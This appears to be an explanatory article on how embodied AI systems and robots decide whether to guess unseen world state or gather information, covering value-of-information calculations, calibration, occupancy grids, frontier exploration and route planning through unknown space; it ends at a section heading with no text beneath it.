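# When an embodied AI should guess unseen world state and when it should stop and gather information

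## How to decide whether looking is worth its cost

An embodied AI senses and acts in a physical or simulated place. Examples include delivery robots, driverless cars and household assistants run by a language model. None of them sees everything relevant to its actions. Walls hide rooms, a parked van hides a pedestrian, and the cup that was on the table this morning may have moved. Researchers call this partial observability.

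Unseen world state is any fact about the surroundings that the agent has not observed, or has not observed recently enough to rely on. An agent whose next step depends on such a fact has four options. It can guess, acting or answering on an assumption without first getting evidence. It can look, for example by driving closer or opening a door. It can ask someone who may know. Or it can decline, and leave the task undone or hand it back. Each option has a drawback. A bad guess may end in a collision, looking takes time, a question interrupts somebody, and a robot that declines too often is useless.

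Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has had a rule for deciding whether to look since the 1960s. The rule is mostly arithmetic, and a small example shows how it works and where it goes wrong.

A robot carrying a parcel stops at a fork. The corridor ahead takes 20 s if it is clear, or 80 s if someone has left a cart that the robot has to work its way past. A detour takes 50 s either way. Based on earlier trips, the chance of a cart is 0.3. The robot cannot see into the corridor from the fork, but it could drive forward for a few seconds to look.

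### Belief, and what an observation does to it

In this field, a belief is a set of probabilities, one for each possible state of the world, given what the agent has observed so far. The term does not imply awareness or conviction. The robot's belief is 0.7 for a clear corridor and 0.3 for a blocked one.

The standard framework for acting on beliefs is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, took it from operations research and applied it to problems in AI such as a robot lost in an office building. They define it by six items, (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

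- S is the set of states the world can be in. In the example the corridor is clear or blocked.
- A is the set of actions: take the corridor, take the detour, look.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. Looking leaves the cart where it is.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. Here it is minus the number of seconds spent.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, say an alarm or silence from a sensor.
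- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives the observation o but never the state s. The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, usually with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

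After each action and observation the agent replaces its old belief b with a new one, b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of s′ before the observation, O weights it by how well s′ fits what the agent observed, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the robot's sensor catches 80% of carts and gives a false alarm in 10% of clear corridors. An alarm can come from a cart (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24) or from a clear corridor (0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07), so after an alarm the chance of a cart is 0.24/0.31, or about 0.77. If the sensor stays silent, the chance is 0.06/0.69, or about 0.09.

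Failing to see something is also evidence. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent in a row of four squares with a goal on the third. The other three squares look alike, and the agent starts with equal belief in each. Its moves east succeed nine times in ten. After it moves east twice without seeing the goal, its belief that it is on the last square rises from 0.33 to 0.74.

If the agent has computed its belief correctly, further detail about its past actions and observations would not help it choose. The framework also treats actions that change the world and actions that gather information in the same way, because most actions do some of both. For example, stopping to ask the way also delays the robot, and driving into a dead end also reveals the dead end. The robot can therefore evaluate asking and declining as it does any other action. If handing the parcel back to a person counted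 as a 35 s delay, the robot could compare that figure with those for its other options.

### The value of a look

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the principle in 1961, and Ronald Howard developed it in a 1966 paper on what he called information value theory. The value of information is the expected result of deciding after an observation, minus the expected result of deciding now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it this way for an agent that is considering a question q:

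VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q, b) · V(b_y) − V(b)

V(b) is the expected result of the best available action under belief b. Each y is a possible answer, and b_y is the belief the agent would hold after hearing it. If the value of asking exceeds its cost, the agent asks. Otherwise, it acts. The same formula applies to looking, with observations in place of answers.

If the robot decides now, it should choose the corridor, which takes an expected 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 38 s, compared with 50 s for the detour. If it could first learn for certain whether the corridor was clear, it would take the corridor 70% of the time and the detour 30% of the time, for an expected 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 29 s. Perfect information would therefore save an average of 9 s. The robot should drive forward to look if that takes less than 9 s, and otherwise take the corridor without looking.

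The imperfect sensor is worth less than a perfect one. It raises an alarm 31% of the time, and the robot then takes the detour. The other 69% of the time it stays silent, and the robot uses the corridor, which takes an expected 25.2 s. The average travel time across both cases is 32.9 s, so one reading is worth 5.1 s.

Looking has value only if some possible result would change what the agent does, and the agent can work this out before it looks. In this example, the corridor is the better route if the chance of a cart is below 50%, and the detour is better if it is above. The robot starts with an estimate of 30%, so it would take the corridor without looking. An alarm would raise that estimate to 77%, and the robot would switch to the detour.

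Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, restate Howard's rule for agents built on language models and include "commit now" as an option with zero cost. They warn that the rule can rank the observations available to an agent but cannot supply one that the designer left out. In their example, an agent sees a single face of a Rubik's Cube through an interface. The right move depends on the colours of stickers on the other faces, which the agent cannot work out from the visible face, so it needs a way to turn the cube.

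The Canadian Traveler Problem is a robot navigation version of the choice between guessing and looking, in which a traveller has a map but some of the roads may be closed. In 2009 Bnaya, Felner and Shimony let the traveller sense a distant road at a cost, with the goal of minimising the total cost of travel and sensing. Finding the best policy is intractable in general, so they developed heuristics for when and where to sense.

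Even a rough heuristic for deciding when to look can lower an agent's total travel cost. *Navigating in Uncertain Environments with Heterogeneous Visibility* (Lee and Ornik, 2026) tests one in a simulated grid of narrow corridors between raised plateaus. Climbing onto a plateau cost three times as much as an ordinary step but brought the surrounding corridors into view. Each choke point had an even chance of being closed. Over 128 random runs, a planner that followed the shortest open route on its map, and replanned when it met a closure, had an average travel cost of 43.75. The paper's planner, which favored routes with a useful view, averaged 36.00. An older planner that works through every possible combination of closures averaged 34.00, but it needed 11 seconds of computing where the paper's planner needed a tenth of a second, and its computing time doubles with each additional place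 that might be closed. The faster planner uses no probabilities, so a person must tune by hand how strongly it favors views, and the right setting depends on how often corridors close.

### Uncertainty is a different quantity

Sending the robot wherever it is most uncertain ignores the costs. Information gain measures how much an observation is expected to reduce uncertainty, regardless of the decision the robot faces. The usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a cart is present with probability p, the uncertainty, or entropy, is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). At p = 0.3 this is 0.88 bits, and a perfect observation removes all of it.

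Two variants keep the odds the same but change the times. In one, the robot gets stuck behind the cart and waits for rescue, so it loses 1,000 s if the corridor is blocked. In the other, the cart causes only the original delay, but the detour takes 90 s.

| Situation | Best guess | After a perfect look | Value of a perfect look | Value of one sensor reading | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 38 s (corridor) | 29 s | 9 s | 5.1 s | 0.88 bits |
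| Blocked corridor costs 1,000 s | 50 s (detour) | 29 s | 21 s | 0 s | 0.88 bits |
| Detour takes 90 s | 38 s (corridor) | 38 s | 0 s | 0 s | 0.88 bits |

The entropy and the sensor's information gain, about 0.35 bits, are the same in every row, but the value of looking differs. With a 90 s detour, the robot should take the corridor even if it knows a cart is there, so looking has no value. With a 1,000 s blockage, a perfect look is worth more than twice as much as before, but this sensor is worthless because the robot would take the detour whatever the reading. The corridor is the better choice only if the chance of a cart is below about 3%, and a reading of no cart lowers that chance only to 9%.

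High stakes also change the probability at which looking is most valuable. In the 1,000 s variant, a perfect look has its greatest value, 29 s, when the chance of a cart is about 3%. The entropy there is only 0.2 bits, so a robot that looked where its map was most uncertain would pass this corridor without checking it.

Maximising information gain is still reasonable when the task is to build a map. Lee and Ornik describe informative path planning, a family of methods that gather as much information as possible within a travel budget. They point out that a robot trying to reach a destination has the opposite priorities.

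Confidence thresholds have a related weakness, which is that an agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below, say, 90% treats trivial and disastrous errors alike. Dong and colleagues tested an agent that instead estimated the value of each question before asking it. They used two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on tasks that included guessing an animal (1 point if right) and diagnosing a disease (10 points). Without tuning, the agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The tasks were conversations, and the unseen facts were mostly in people's heads, so the result applies to a robot in a building only by analogy.

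### When the belief is wrong

All these figures depend on the 0.3 probability that a cart is in the corridor. Suppose that probability is correct, but the robot estimates it at 0.02. The robot then calculates that taking the corridor would average 21.2 s and that perfect information would reduce this to 20.6 s, so it expects a look to save 0.6 s. If looking takes 3 s, the robot never looks. Its trips average 38 s, when looking first would reduce the average to 32 s, including the time spent looking.

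With the 1,000 s blockage, the same error is far worse because it also leads the robot to guess wrong. A robot that puts the chance of a blockage at 0.02 expects the corridor to take 39.6 s, less than the detour, when the true average is 314 s. Too much caution does less harm in the original case, where a robot that put the chance at 0.5 would spend up to 15 s on a look worth 9 s.

Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the agent is right, therefore matters. If a calibrated robot gives each of many corridors a 30% chance of containing a cart, about 30% of them will contain one. An overconfident agent skips the looks that would expose its error because it calculates that they aren't worthwhile.

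The POMDP framework assumes that the agent's beliefs are calibrated. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the belief matches the true probabilities because the agent computes it from a correct model of the world and its sensors. A language model's probabilities are not guaranteed to be calibrated. Dong and colleagues had the model state its own probabilities before and after an imagined answer, so any error in its confidence also affects the calculated value of the question. Engineers can partly correct such errors. Conformal prediction, for instance, uses a system's past errors to set a threshold so that the true answer falls in the predicted set at a chosen rate.

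One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true, where lower is better. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen language models to play text adventures while keeping a list of claims about the game world, each labelled with how certain it was. Over an episode, the Brier score fell from 0.40 to 0.28, which they interpret as improving calibration. Some of the fall probably happened because the agent knew more, which also lowers the score. The share of claims labelled "confirmed" rose from 21% to 52% as it explored.

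### Looks that pay off only together

The calculation so far considers one look at a time, which can undervalue looking. In the 1,000 s blockage example, a single sensor reading is worth nothing, so a robot that considers only the next reading would never take one. But suppose the robot can take two readings with independent errors. If neither detects a cart, the chance of a cart drops to about 2%, which is below the 3% threshold, and the robot can take the corridor. The pair saves 5.6 s on average, before subtracting the time spent on readings. If each reading takes 2 s and the robot takes the second only when the first detects nothing, it still saves about 2 s on average.

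Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this decision with a well-known puzzle. One of two doors hides a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, which brings a penalty of 100. Each listen carries a penalty of 1 and correctly identifies the tiger's side 85% of the time. After one listen, opening the door more likely to hide the reward has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent should not open it yet. After two listens that agree, the expected value is about +6.7. The best long-run plan is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required difference rises to five.

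Information need not show diminishing returns, and the first small amount can be worth nothing. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published this point in 1984, as Whitmeyer (2024) recounts in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. So when an agent must pick the best of many identical-looking alternatives on a limited measuring budget, it often does better to ignore some of them completely than to spread the budget evenly, as *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* shows.

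An agent can avoid this error by valuing whole plans for gathering information, as a full POMDP solution does. The computation required grows quickly, so working systems often plan only one step ahead. Dong and colleagues' agent simulates a single question and answer ahead, so in principle it could make this error.

### Where an agent keeps what it has not seen

To decide whether to look, an agent needs some way to register that a fact is missing. An occupancy grid, a robot map made of small cells that each hold the probability of an obstacle, can mark a cell as unknown. Some older planning programs similarly gave each statement the value true, false or unknown. Kaelbling and colleagues object that these three values are too coarse because they can't represent partial confidence. An agent that is fairly sure of the combination to a lock, for example, might sensibly try it before going to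 find out more. Still, a planner can test whether a value is unknown and act on the result.

In most language-model agents, by contrast, the surrounding program adds the task, past actions and resulting observations to one growing text, and the model produces the next action from that text. *PABU* (2026) describes this as the standard design. It doesn't require a list of unopened drawers, and any belief the agent has about them is implicit in how the model processes the text.

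In principle this loses nothing, since the full history contains everything an agent needs to compute the right belief, but the model may not compute it. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. They took 100 cases in which an agent had ignored something it had just observed, added yes-or-no questions to the history, and measured how strongly the model favoured each answer. Before the agent acted, the model favoured neither. After the agent acted, but before it received the result, the model strongly favoured the wrong answer. The observation then shifted it only slightly, and it stayed wrong. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. Because they selected cases in which the agents had failed, the probes show how such failures happen but not how often. When the researchers wrote the true state into the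 text, the agents succeeded much more often, which suggests that they had lacked the right belief rather than the ability to act on it.

Condensing the history does not necessarily help. Singh and colleagues argue that a free-form summary reduces the range of possibilities to a single best guess. *Belief Memory* (2026) makes the same criticism of agents' long-term memories, which store conclusions drawn from noisy observations as settled facts. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) departs furthest from this approach by moving the belief into a separate program and hiding the raw history from the language model.

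Without these additions to the usual design, mapping robots and language-model agents record unseen parts of the world differently. A mapping robot's map marks the cells of a room it has not entered as unknown, so its planner has to handle them somehow. A language-model agent works from text in which an unopened drawer may never appear.

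## A robot mapping a building: unseen space is stored as unknown

A wheeled robot starts at the entrance of an office floor for which it has no map. Its laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest surface in every direction, up to 8 m away. The floor is 20 m square, and the mapping software divides it into 40,000 cells, each 10 cm on a side. Before the first scan, every cell is marked unknown. The robot updates the cells its sensor can reach and uses those still marked unknown to decide where to drive next.

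Such a map is called an occupancy grid. Moravec and Elfes (1985), in *High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar*, built an early one for Neptune, a robot at Carnegie Mellon University with a ring of 24 sonar sensors. Each sensor sent out a pulse of sound in a beam 30 degrees wide and timed the echo. An echo from 3 m away meant that the cone in front of the sensor was probably empty out to about 3 m, and that something stood somewhere on the arc at the end of the cone.

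Moravec and Elfes gave each cell two numbers, one for the evidence that it was empty and one for the evidence that it was occupied. Both started at 0. Two readings that each gave 0.5 for empty combined to give 0.75. A reading that detected an object did not show where on the arc the object was. The software therefore reduced the evidence for occupancy wherever other readings had found empty space, then rescaled the rest to add up to 1 along the arc. Each new viewpoint narrowed the object's possible positions. A few hundred readings produced a map of about 90 square metres with objects placed to within 30 cm, and the robot Neptune used such maps to cross a cluttered laboratory.

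### Turning readings into probabilities

Most later robots store a single probability per cell. *Occupancy Grids* (Elfes, 2013), an overview from 1990, starts every cell at 0.5, meaning that it is equally likely to be occupied or empty. Elfes works out that one reading from a perfect sensor would set the cells between the sensor and the measured distance to 0, set the cell at that distance to 1, and leave every cell beyond it at 0.5. When the office robot's laser hits a wall, the room behind the wall therefore remains unknown.

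Real sensors make errors, so each reading only shifts the probability. The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, where a cell with probability p of being occupied has the value

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.5 gives 0, higher probabilities give positive values and lower ones negative values. Barratt (2017), in *Active Robotic Mapping through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writes the update in this form:

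L_new = L_old + ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Here q is the probability of an obstacle given the new reading alone, and p₀ is the starting probability. The last term keeps the software from counting p₀ again with every reading. If p₀ is 0.5, that term is 0 and the update is a single addition.

Suppose two laser readings each indicate a 0.7 probability that a cell contains an obstacle. Each reading adds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 to the cell's log-odds, which rise from 0 to 1.69, a probability of 0.845. If the second reading instead indicates 0.3, it subtracts 0.85, which returns the log-odds to 0 and the probability to 0.5.

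Berlenko and Krinkin (2026) report in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* that log-odds updating is still the default in widely used mapping software such as Google Cartographer and SLAM Toolbox. These programs usually cap the value, often at ±10, where +10 corresponds to an occupancy probability of 0.99995. The cap lets the robot correct its map sooner after something moves. In Berlenko and Krinkin's settings, a hit adds 2 and a beam that passes through a cell subtracts 0.5. If the office robot scans a box in the corridor 100 times and somebody then removes the box, an uncapped cell would stand at 200 and need 400 clear readings to return to 0, while a cell capped at 10 would need 20.

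The cap helps only once the robot looks again. The standard update assumes that the building does not change, so a corridor that was clear this morning stays marked as free all day. Elfes described a partial remedy. A robot gradually loses track of its exact position as it drives, and the software can blur older parts of the map to reflect that uncertainty. But the blurring depends on how far the robot has driven, so after a night on its charger the robot would start with a map as sharp as the evening before, even if cleaners had moved things.

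The robot usually needs to label cells before it can act on the map. Under the simplest rule, from Elfes, a cell is occupied above 0.5, empty below it and unknown at exactly 0.5. Elfes also suggests a band of unknown values for some applications, and this became common practice. İşleyen, van de Molengraft and Arslan (2025), in *Action-Aware Pro-Active Safe Exploration for Mobile Robot Mapping*, use two thresholds and treat everything between them as unknown. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, one reading at 0.7 would leave the office robot's cell unknown, and a second would make it occupied. The further apart the thresholds are, the more evidence the robot needs before it labels a cell occupied or empty.

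### Two different reasons for 0.5

A cell at 0.5 may be one that no beam has reached, or one with many readings that disagree, for example because people keep walking through it. *A Simulation-based End-to-End Learning Framework for Evidential Occupancy Grid Mapping* (2021) lists this ambiguity among the deficiencies of the standard grid. The two cases call for different actions, because one clear view will probably settle a cell hidden behind a cabinet, while another view of a busy doorway may only add to the disagreement.

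The earliest grids avoided this problem by storing two numbers for each cell. In *Sensor Fusion in Certainty Grids for Mobile Robots* (1988), Moravec recalled that both numbers were 0 in unknown cells and high in inconsistent ones. The laboratory later found that its programs could manage with one number, and without the second the grids no longer distinguished unknown cells from inconsistent ones.

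Engineers can distinguish unobserved cells from observed ones in several ways. The simplest is to give each unobserved cell a label outside the range of probabilities and remove it at the first reading. Another is to store each cell's number of readings next to its log-odds. A third is to use an evidential grid, which divides a total of 1 for each cell among "occupied", "free" and an uncommitted share that supports neither. An unobserved cell is entirely uncommitted.

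In such a grid, a reading of 0.7 assigns 0.4 to "occupied" and leaves 0.6 uncommitted. Splitting the uncommitted share equally between "occupied" and "free" recovers the probability, 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Dempster's rule, the usual way to combine two readings, multiplies their shares, discards the contradictory part and rescales the rest to sum to 1. If the second reading is 0.3, it assigns 0.4 to "free", so the contradictory part is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The uncommitted share is then 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.84, or 0.43.

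| Readings of the cell | Probability (log-odds method) | Count n | Occupied / free / uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| One at 0.7, one at 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.29 / 0.29 / 0.43 |
| Ten at 0.7, ten at 0.3 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.003 |
| Two at 0.7 | 0.845 | 2 | 0.64 / 0 / 0.36 |

The probability is the same in the first three rows, but either remedy distinguishes them. *Deep Inverse Sensor Models as Priors for evidential Occupancy Mapping* (Bauer, Kuhnert and Eckstein, 2020) describes another use for the uncommitted share. Its grid combines a neural network's estimates with direct geometric measurements, and the uncommitted share shows which cells rest on the network's estimate alone.

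It is less clear whether evidential grids make better maps. In one of Berlenko and Krinkin's simulations, an evidential grid initially drew the edges of obstacles 12% more sharply than log-odds did. After they adjusted the settings so that a single reading changed the probability equally in both systems, the evidential grid was 22% worse. In a separate test, they planned 500 routes on both kinds of map. Planning succeeded 99.8% of the time on both, and 76% of the routes were identical cell for cell. The choice therefore hardly matters for drawing a map and driving on it. But their tests on real buildings left out unobserved cells, and none of their tests measured whether the uncommitted share helps a robot decide where to look, which is the main reason to want it here.

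The starting value of 0.5 is also a poorly calibrated estimate of whether an unseen cell contains an obstacle, because most of an office floor is open and obstacles probably fill well under half of the unseen cells. Moravec's laboratory started one map of 32 × 32 cells at about 1/8 instead, the share of cells that its outer walls would fill. Barratt simulated a city in which each cell had a 10% chance of containing a building, but still started the map at 0.5 to guarantee that uncertainty would fall as the robot explored. With a starting value of 0.1, uncertainty can rise. If a sensor that is right 80% of the time reports a building, the cell's probability goes from 0.1 to 0.31 and its entropy from 0.47 bits to 0.89. In practice 0.5 serves as a marker for "no data", and a planner that treats it as the chance of an obstacle is misinterpreting it.

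### What independent cells lose

A full belief about the floor would give a probability to every possible map. Even Barratt's small grid of 25 × 25 cells has 2⁶²⁵ possible maps, far too many to list. The standard method therefore treats the cells as independent and stores one number for each. Elfes defends this by arguing that the contents of one cell do not generally cause the contents of another, and that the resulting maps are good enough for most tasks, though not for recovering precise shapes.

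But cells can be related without causing each other. If the office robot has seen a wall on both sides of a 10 cm gap, the gap is very likely wall too, and a row of evenly spaced doors suggests a row of similar rooms. The grid leaves both the gap and the rooms at 0.5, which is why some researchers train models to predict unmapped space.

The method also treats successive readings as independent, which can do more harm. Suppose the robot parks in front of a glass door and its laser passes straight through. Ten readings at 0.3 lower the occupancy probability of the door's cells to 0.0002. All ten contain the same error, so the tenth adds almost no information beyond the first, yet each reading raises the robot's confidence by the same amount. The robot has now stored a wrong guess as a well-supported observation. Neither a reading count nor an evidential grid would reveal the error, because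 none of the readings conflict.

### Driving to the edge of the known

The first scan from the entrance fills in a stretch of hallway. Beyond the scanner's range, and through each open doorway, the free cells give way to unknown ones. Brian Yamauchi proposed in 1997 that a robot should drive to these boundaries, which he called frontiers. Topiwala, Inani and Kathpal (2018), in *Frontier Based Exploration for Autonomous Robot*, describe his procedure before presenting a faster version. It runs as a loop:

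1. The robot sweeps its sensors through 360 degrees and adds the readings to the grid.
2. The software finds the boundary cells between free and unknown space and joins neighbouring ones into frontier regions. It ignores very small regions.
3. It selects the nearest accessible region that the robot has not visited, and plans the shortest obstacle-free path there.
4. The robot follows the path and steers around anything unexpected, such as a person.
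5. When it arrives, the software records the place as visited and the loop starts again. If the robot makes no progress for a set time, the software records the place as inaccessible and picks another.
6. Exploration ends when no accessible, unvisited frontier remains.

Yamauchi's project page, *Frontier-Based Exploration*, shows the method on a real robot in an office crowded with desks, chairs and bookshelves. The robot started in a hallway, turned in at a doorway, explored the whole office and then continued down the hallway. It stayed in the office until no frontiers were left there because the nearest one was always inside, not because it had been told what a room was.

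The centre of a curved frontier may fall in unknown space or inside an obstacle, where the path planner cannot send the robot. Topiwala and colleagues therefore sent their robot, a TurtleBot 2, to the middle cell of the frontier instead. It mapped a real indoor space in about 17 minutes.

Frontier exploration never calculates what a look is worth. It sends the robot to the nearest place where looking is possible, even if that place is a corner behind a photocopier. An alternative is to estimate the information gain of each move. Since the cells are independent, the entropy of the whole map, H(b), is the sum of the entropies of its cells. The robot chooses the move u with the largest expected reduction:

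gain(u) = H(b) − Σ_z Pr(z | b, u) · H(b_z)

Each z is a possible set of readings after the move, and b_z is the map that would result. With a sensor that is right 80% of the time, one reading gives an average of 0.28 bits of information about a cell at 0.5, but only 0.06 about a cell at 0.95. The formula therefore favors moves toward unknown space without an explicit rule about frontiers. But it gives the busy doorway at 0.5 the same value as an unseen cell, so a robot that uses it on a plain grid may keep going back to look at people walking past.

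Barratt points out two further problems. The number of possible readings can grow exponentially, which makes the sum slow to compute, and the formula accounts for only the next move. Planning one move ahead was still enough in a simulation of a drone mapping buildings through smoke. Over 1,000 random maps, the one-step rule scored 251, where the score is the total reduction in entropy, and random movement scored 92. The best of three neural networks trained for the task scored 255, a small difference given how much the scores varied between maps. But the drone could sense only adjacent cells, which kept the calculation simple.

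The robot should also consider how far away each viewpoint is. Suppose the office robot can drive 20 m to a spot from which it would see 600 unknown cells, or 4 m to one from which it would see 200. At 0.28 bits per cell, the first offers about 170 bits and the second 56. That is about 8 bits per metre of driving for the first and 14 for the second, so the robot should go to the nearer one first. İşleyen and colleagues rank viewpoints by this kind of ratio. In simulations and on a real robot, their method mapped much faster than choosing by information alone. They explain that the robot must eventually observe every informative frontier to finish the map, so the order changes how far it drives but has little effect on what it learns.

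### Deciding that the map is finished

A robot will never observe some cells, such as those inside a concrete pillar, so it cannot wait for every unknown cell to disappear before it stops. *An Integrated Approach to Goal Selection in Mobile Robot Exploration* (Kulich, Kubalík and Přeučil, 2019) ends exploration when the robot can reach no remaining unexplored area, and assumes that the environment has an outer boundary. This assumption is necessary because an open door can otherwise draw the robot outside. In a simulation by Topiwala and colleagues, the robot finished the room and then headed for the last frontier, at a door that led to open space outside.

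Waiting for the last frontier also takes a long time. Luperto, Ferrara and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Map Completeness in Robot Exploration*, cite earlier work in which robots spent up to 71% of their time on the last 10% of the area. Strategies that rush toward large unknown spaces leave corners behind, and the robot has to cross the building again to collect them. Placed and Castellanos (2022), in *Enough is Enough*, complained that researchers had recently paid no attention to the question of when to stop. Luperto and colleagues review the rules in use, each of which has a weakness:

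| Stop when | Weakness |
|---|---|
| No frontier remains | The robot spends much of its time on trivial corners |
| A time limit expires | Someone must set it for each building, and the map may be incomplete |
| The map covers a given share of the area | The robot must know or infer the total area, and the missing part may be important |
| The map's entropy is low or stops falling | This does not guarantee a complete map, and often needs prior knowledge of the building |
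| Two maps made some minutes apart match | The robot may just have been driving between distant frontiers |

Luperto and colleagues' own rule stops the robot when the map looks complete. People can usually tell from a floor plan whether a room is missing, so they trained a neural network to do the same on more than 20,000 partial maps from simulated robots in 100 buildings. A map counted as explored if the robot had covered at least 70% of the area and no unexplored patch was larger than 1 square metre. In 50 new simulated runs, the network stopped the robot 37% earlier on average than a rule based on matching maps, with less than 1% of the area still missing.

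This rule is a guess about unseen space, so it is sometimes wrong. In a larger test on 3,009 partial maps, the network was set to be cautious but still wrongly classified 21 as explored. In all 21, the robot had missed an entire room because no laser beam had gone through the door, and the map looked finished without it. The time saved may well be worth an occasional missed room for a robot that vacuums floors, but probably not for one searching for survivors. The network also correctly judged 64 maps of real, furnished buildings to be incomplete, but that test included no finished maps, so it could not show whether the network would recognize a finished map of a furnished building.

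A robot can also miss a room if it explores until no frontiers remain. A laser detects a closed door as a flat surface, like a wall. The map then has free cells in front of the door, occupied cells at its surface, and unknown cells behind it. No free cell touches an unknown one, so there is no frontier, and the office robot will mark the floor as finished while the meeting room is still unknown.

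### What a route planner does with unknown cells

Suppose someone sends the robot to the kitchen while half the map is still unknown. It knows a 60 m route. There may also be a 40 m route, but the robot hasn't seen 10 m in the middle of it.

A cautious planner treats unknown cells as blocked and takes the 60 m route. İşleyen and colleagues plan this way, allowing paths only through cells observed to be free, after trimming the edges of that area by the robot's radius plus a margin. A path inside the trimmed area cannot hit a fixed obstacle as long as every cell marked free is free, which their method assumes. But if the known part of the map contains no route, the planner reports failure, even if the kitchen is just around an unseen corner.

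The opposite policy is the free-space assumption. *Sensor-Based Planning with the Freespace Assumption* defines it as assuming that terrain is clear unless the robot knows otherwise, planning the shortest path, and planning again when the robot finds an obstacle. Under this policy, the office robot heads for the shortcut. If it drives 15 m and finds the passage bricked up, it drives back and takes the long route, for a total of 90 m. Trying the shortcut is shorter on average if the chance of a blockage is below 40%.

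The policy of assuming that unseen space is clear is popular because it gives the planner just one map to plan on. Koenig, Smirnov and Tovey (2003), in *Performance Bounds for Planning in Unknown Terrain*, note that planning for every contingency is typically intractable. Each time a route turns out to be blocked, the robot adds at least one blocked cell to its map, so in a building that does not change it must eventually either arrive or run out of possible routes, though it may take many detours. *Sensor-Based Planning with the Freespace Assumption* proves good performance guarantees on grids but shows that the policy is not worst-case optimal in general. Replanning can be quick. Koenig and Likhachev (2005), in *Fast Replanning for Navigation in Unknown Terrain*, discuss D*, an algorithm used extensively on robots that saves time by repairing the affected part of its previous search instead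 of starting again.

A planner can also take a middle course between these two policies by allowing unknown cells but counting each unseen metre as more than 1 m. If each counts as 2 m, the shortcut comes to 30 + 20 = 50 m and the robot takes it. If each counts as 4 m, the total is 70 m and the robot stays on the known route. *Map-Based Strategies for Robot Navigation in Unknown Environments* (1996) compared optimistic, pessimistic and average assumptions about unseen ground on randomly generated terrain, and found that average values worked best across small regions. Elfes applied a similar idea to every cell, penalising a path for its length and for the probability of an obstacle in each cell it crosses. Moravec compared this to a landscape in which likely obstacles are hills and a safe path follows the valleys, and suggested that the program should perhaps stop if even the best path climbs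 too high.

### When the optimistic guess is safe

A wrong guess about the shortcut means some extra driving for the robot, but one about the next metre of floor could cause a collision. The robot can therefore plan its route on the free-space assumption only if it also controls its speed based on what it has observed.

A robot moving at speed v that can brake at a rate a travels v²/2a before it stops. At 2 m/s, with braking of 1 m/s², that is 4/2 = 2 m. If the robot has observed that the next 2 m are free, it can drive toward unknown space at full speed, because it can still stop if the cells beyond contain a wall. It also needs a margin for reaction time, since it travels another 0.4 m if the software takes 0.2 s to process a scan and apply the brakes.

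The same formula gives the highest safe speed for a given length of visible free floor. When the robot approaches a corner and can see only 0.5 m of free floor along its path, it should move no faster than √(2 × 1 × 0.5) = 1 m/s, or slower once reaction time is included. Slowing down delays the robot by a second or two, but it gives the scanner time to observe the floor before the robot commits to crossing it, so the robot doesn't have to stop and inspect the corner.

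The calculation assumes that observed free space stays free. The robot needs 2 s to stop from 2 m/s. A person walking toward it at 1.5 m/s covers 3 m in that time, so the robot needs 5 m of clear floor instead of 2 m. The calculation also assumes that the observations are right. If the laser has marked a glass door as free space, the door can be within the robot's stopping distance, and a speed limit derived from the map won't prevent a collision.

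### What the grid leaves out

The office robot has now finished its map, meaning it has no frontiers left to visit. The map records only whether something solid occupies each cell. Elfes proposed that cells could also hold other properties, such as danger or reachability, but a designer has to choose each property in advance and supply a sensor model for it.

A closed drawer shows up as a strip of occupied cells with unknown cells behind it, just as the concrete pillar does. The grid marks the inside as unknown but doesn't record that the robot could find out what is there by pulling a handle. Many other facts have no cell. A stove occupies the same space whether it is on or off, and a mug occupies the same space whether it is full or empty. A person standing beside a doorway fills the same few cells whether she is about to step out or is waiting for the robot to pass. The map doesn't mark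 these facts as unknown, so nothing in it could prompt the robot to check them.

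## Robots that predict the rooms they have not entered

An occupancy grid leaves each cell in an unseen room at a 0.5 probability of being occupied, but some robots guess the layout of those rooms and use the guesses to choose which frontier to visit next.

*MAPLE* (Aladum and Ahmed, 2026) describes one such planner. It generates several versions of the unseen part of the building and estimates how much new floor the robot would see from each frontier in each version. The robot then drives to the best frontier through space it has observed. The planner never adds its guesses to the map, and it generates new ones before the next decision.

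### Scoring a frontier on guessed maps

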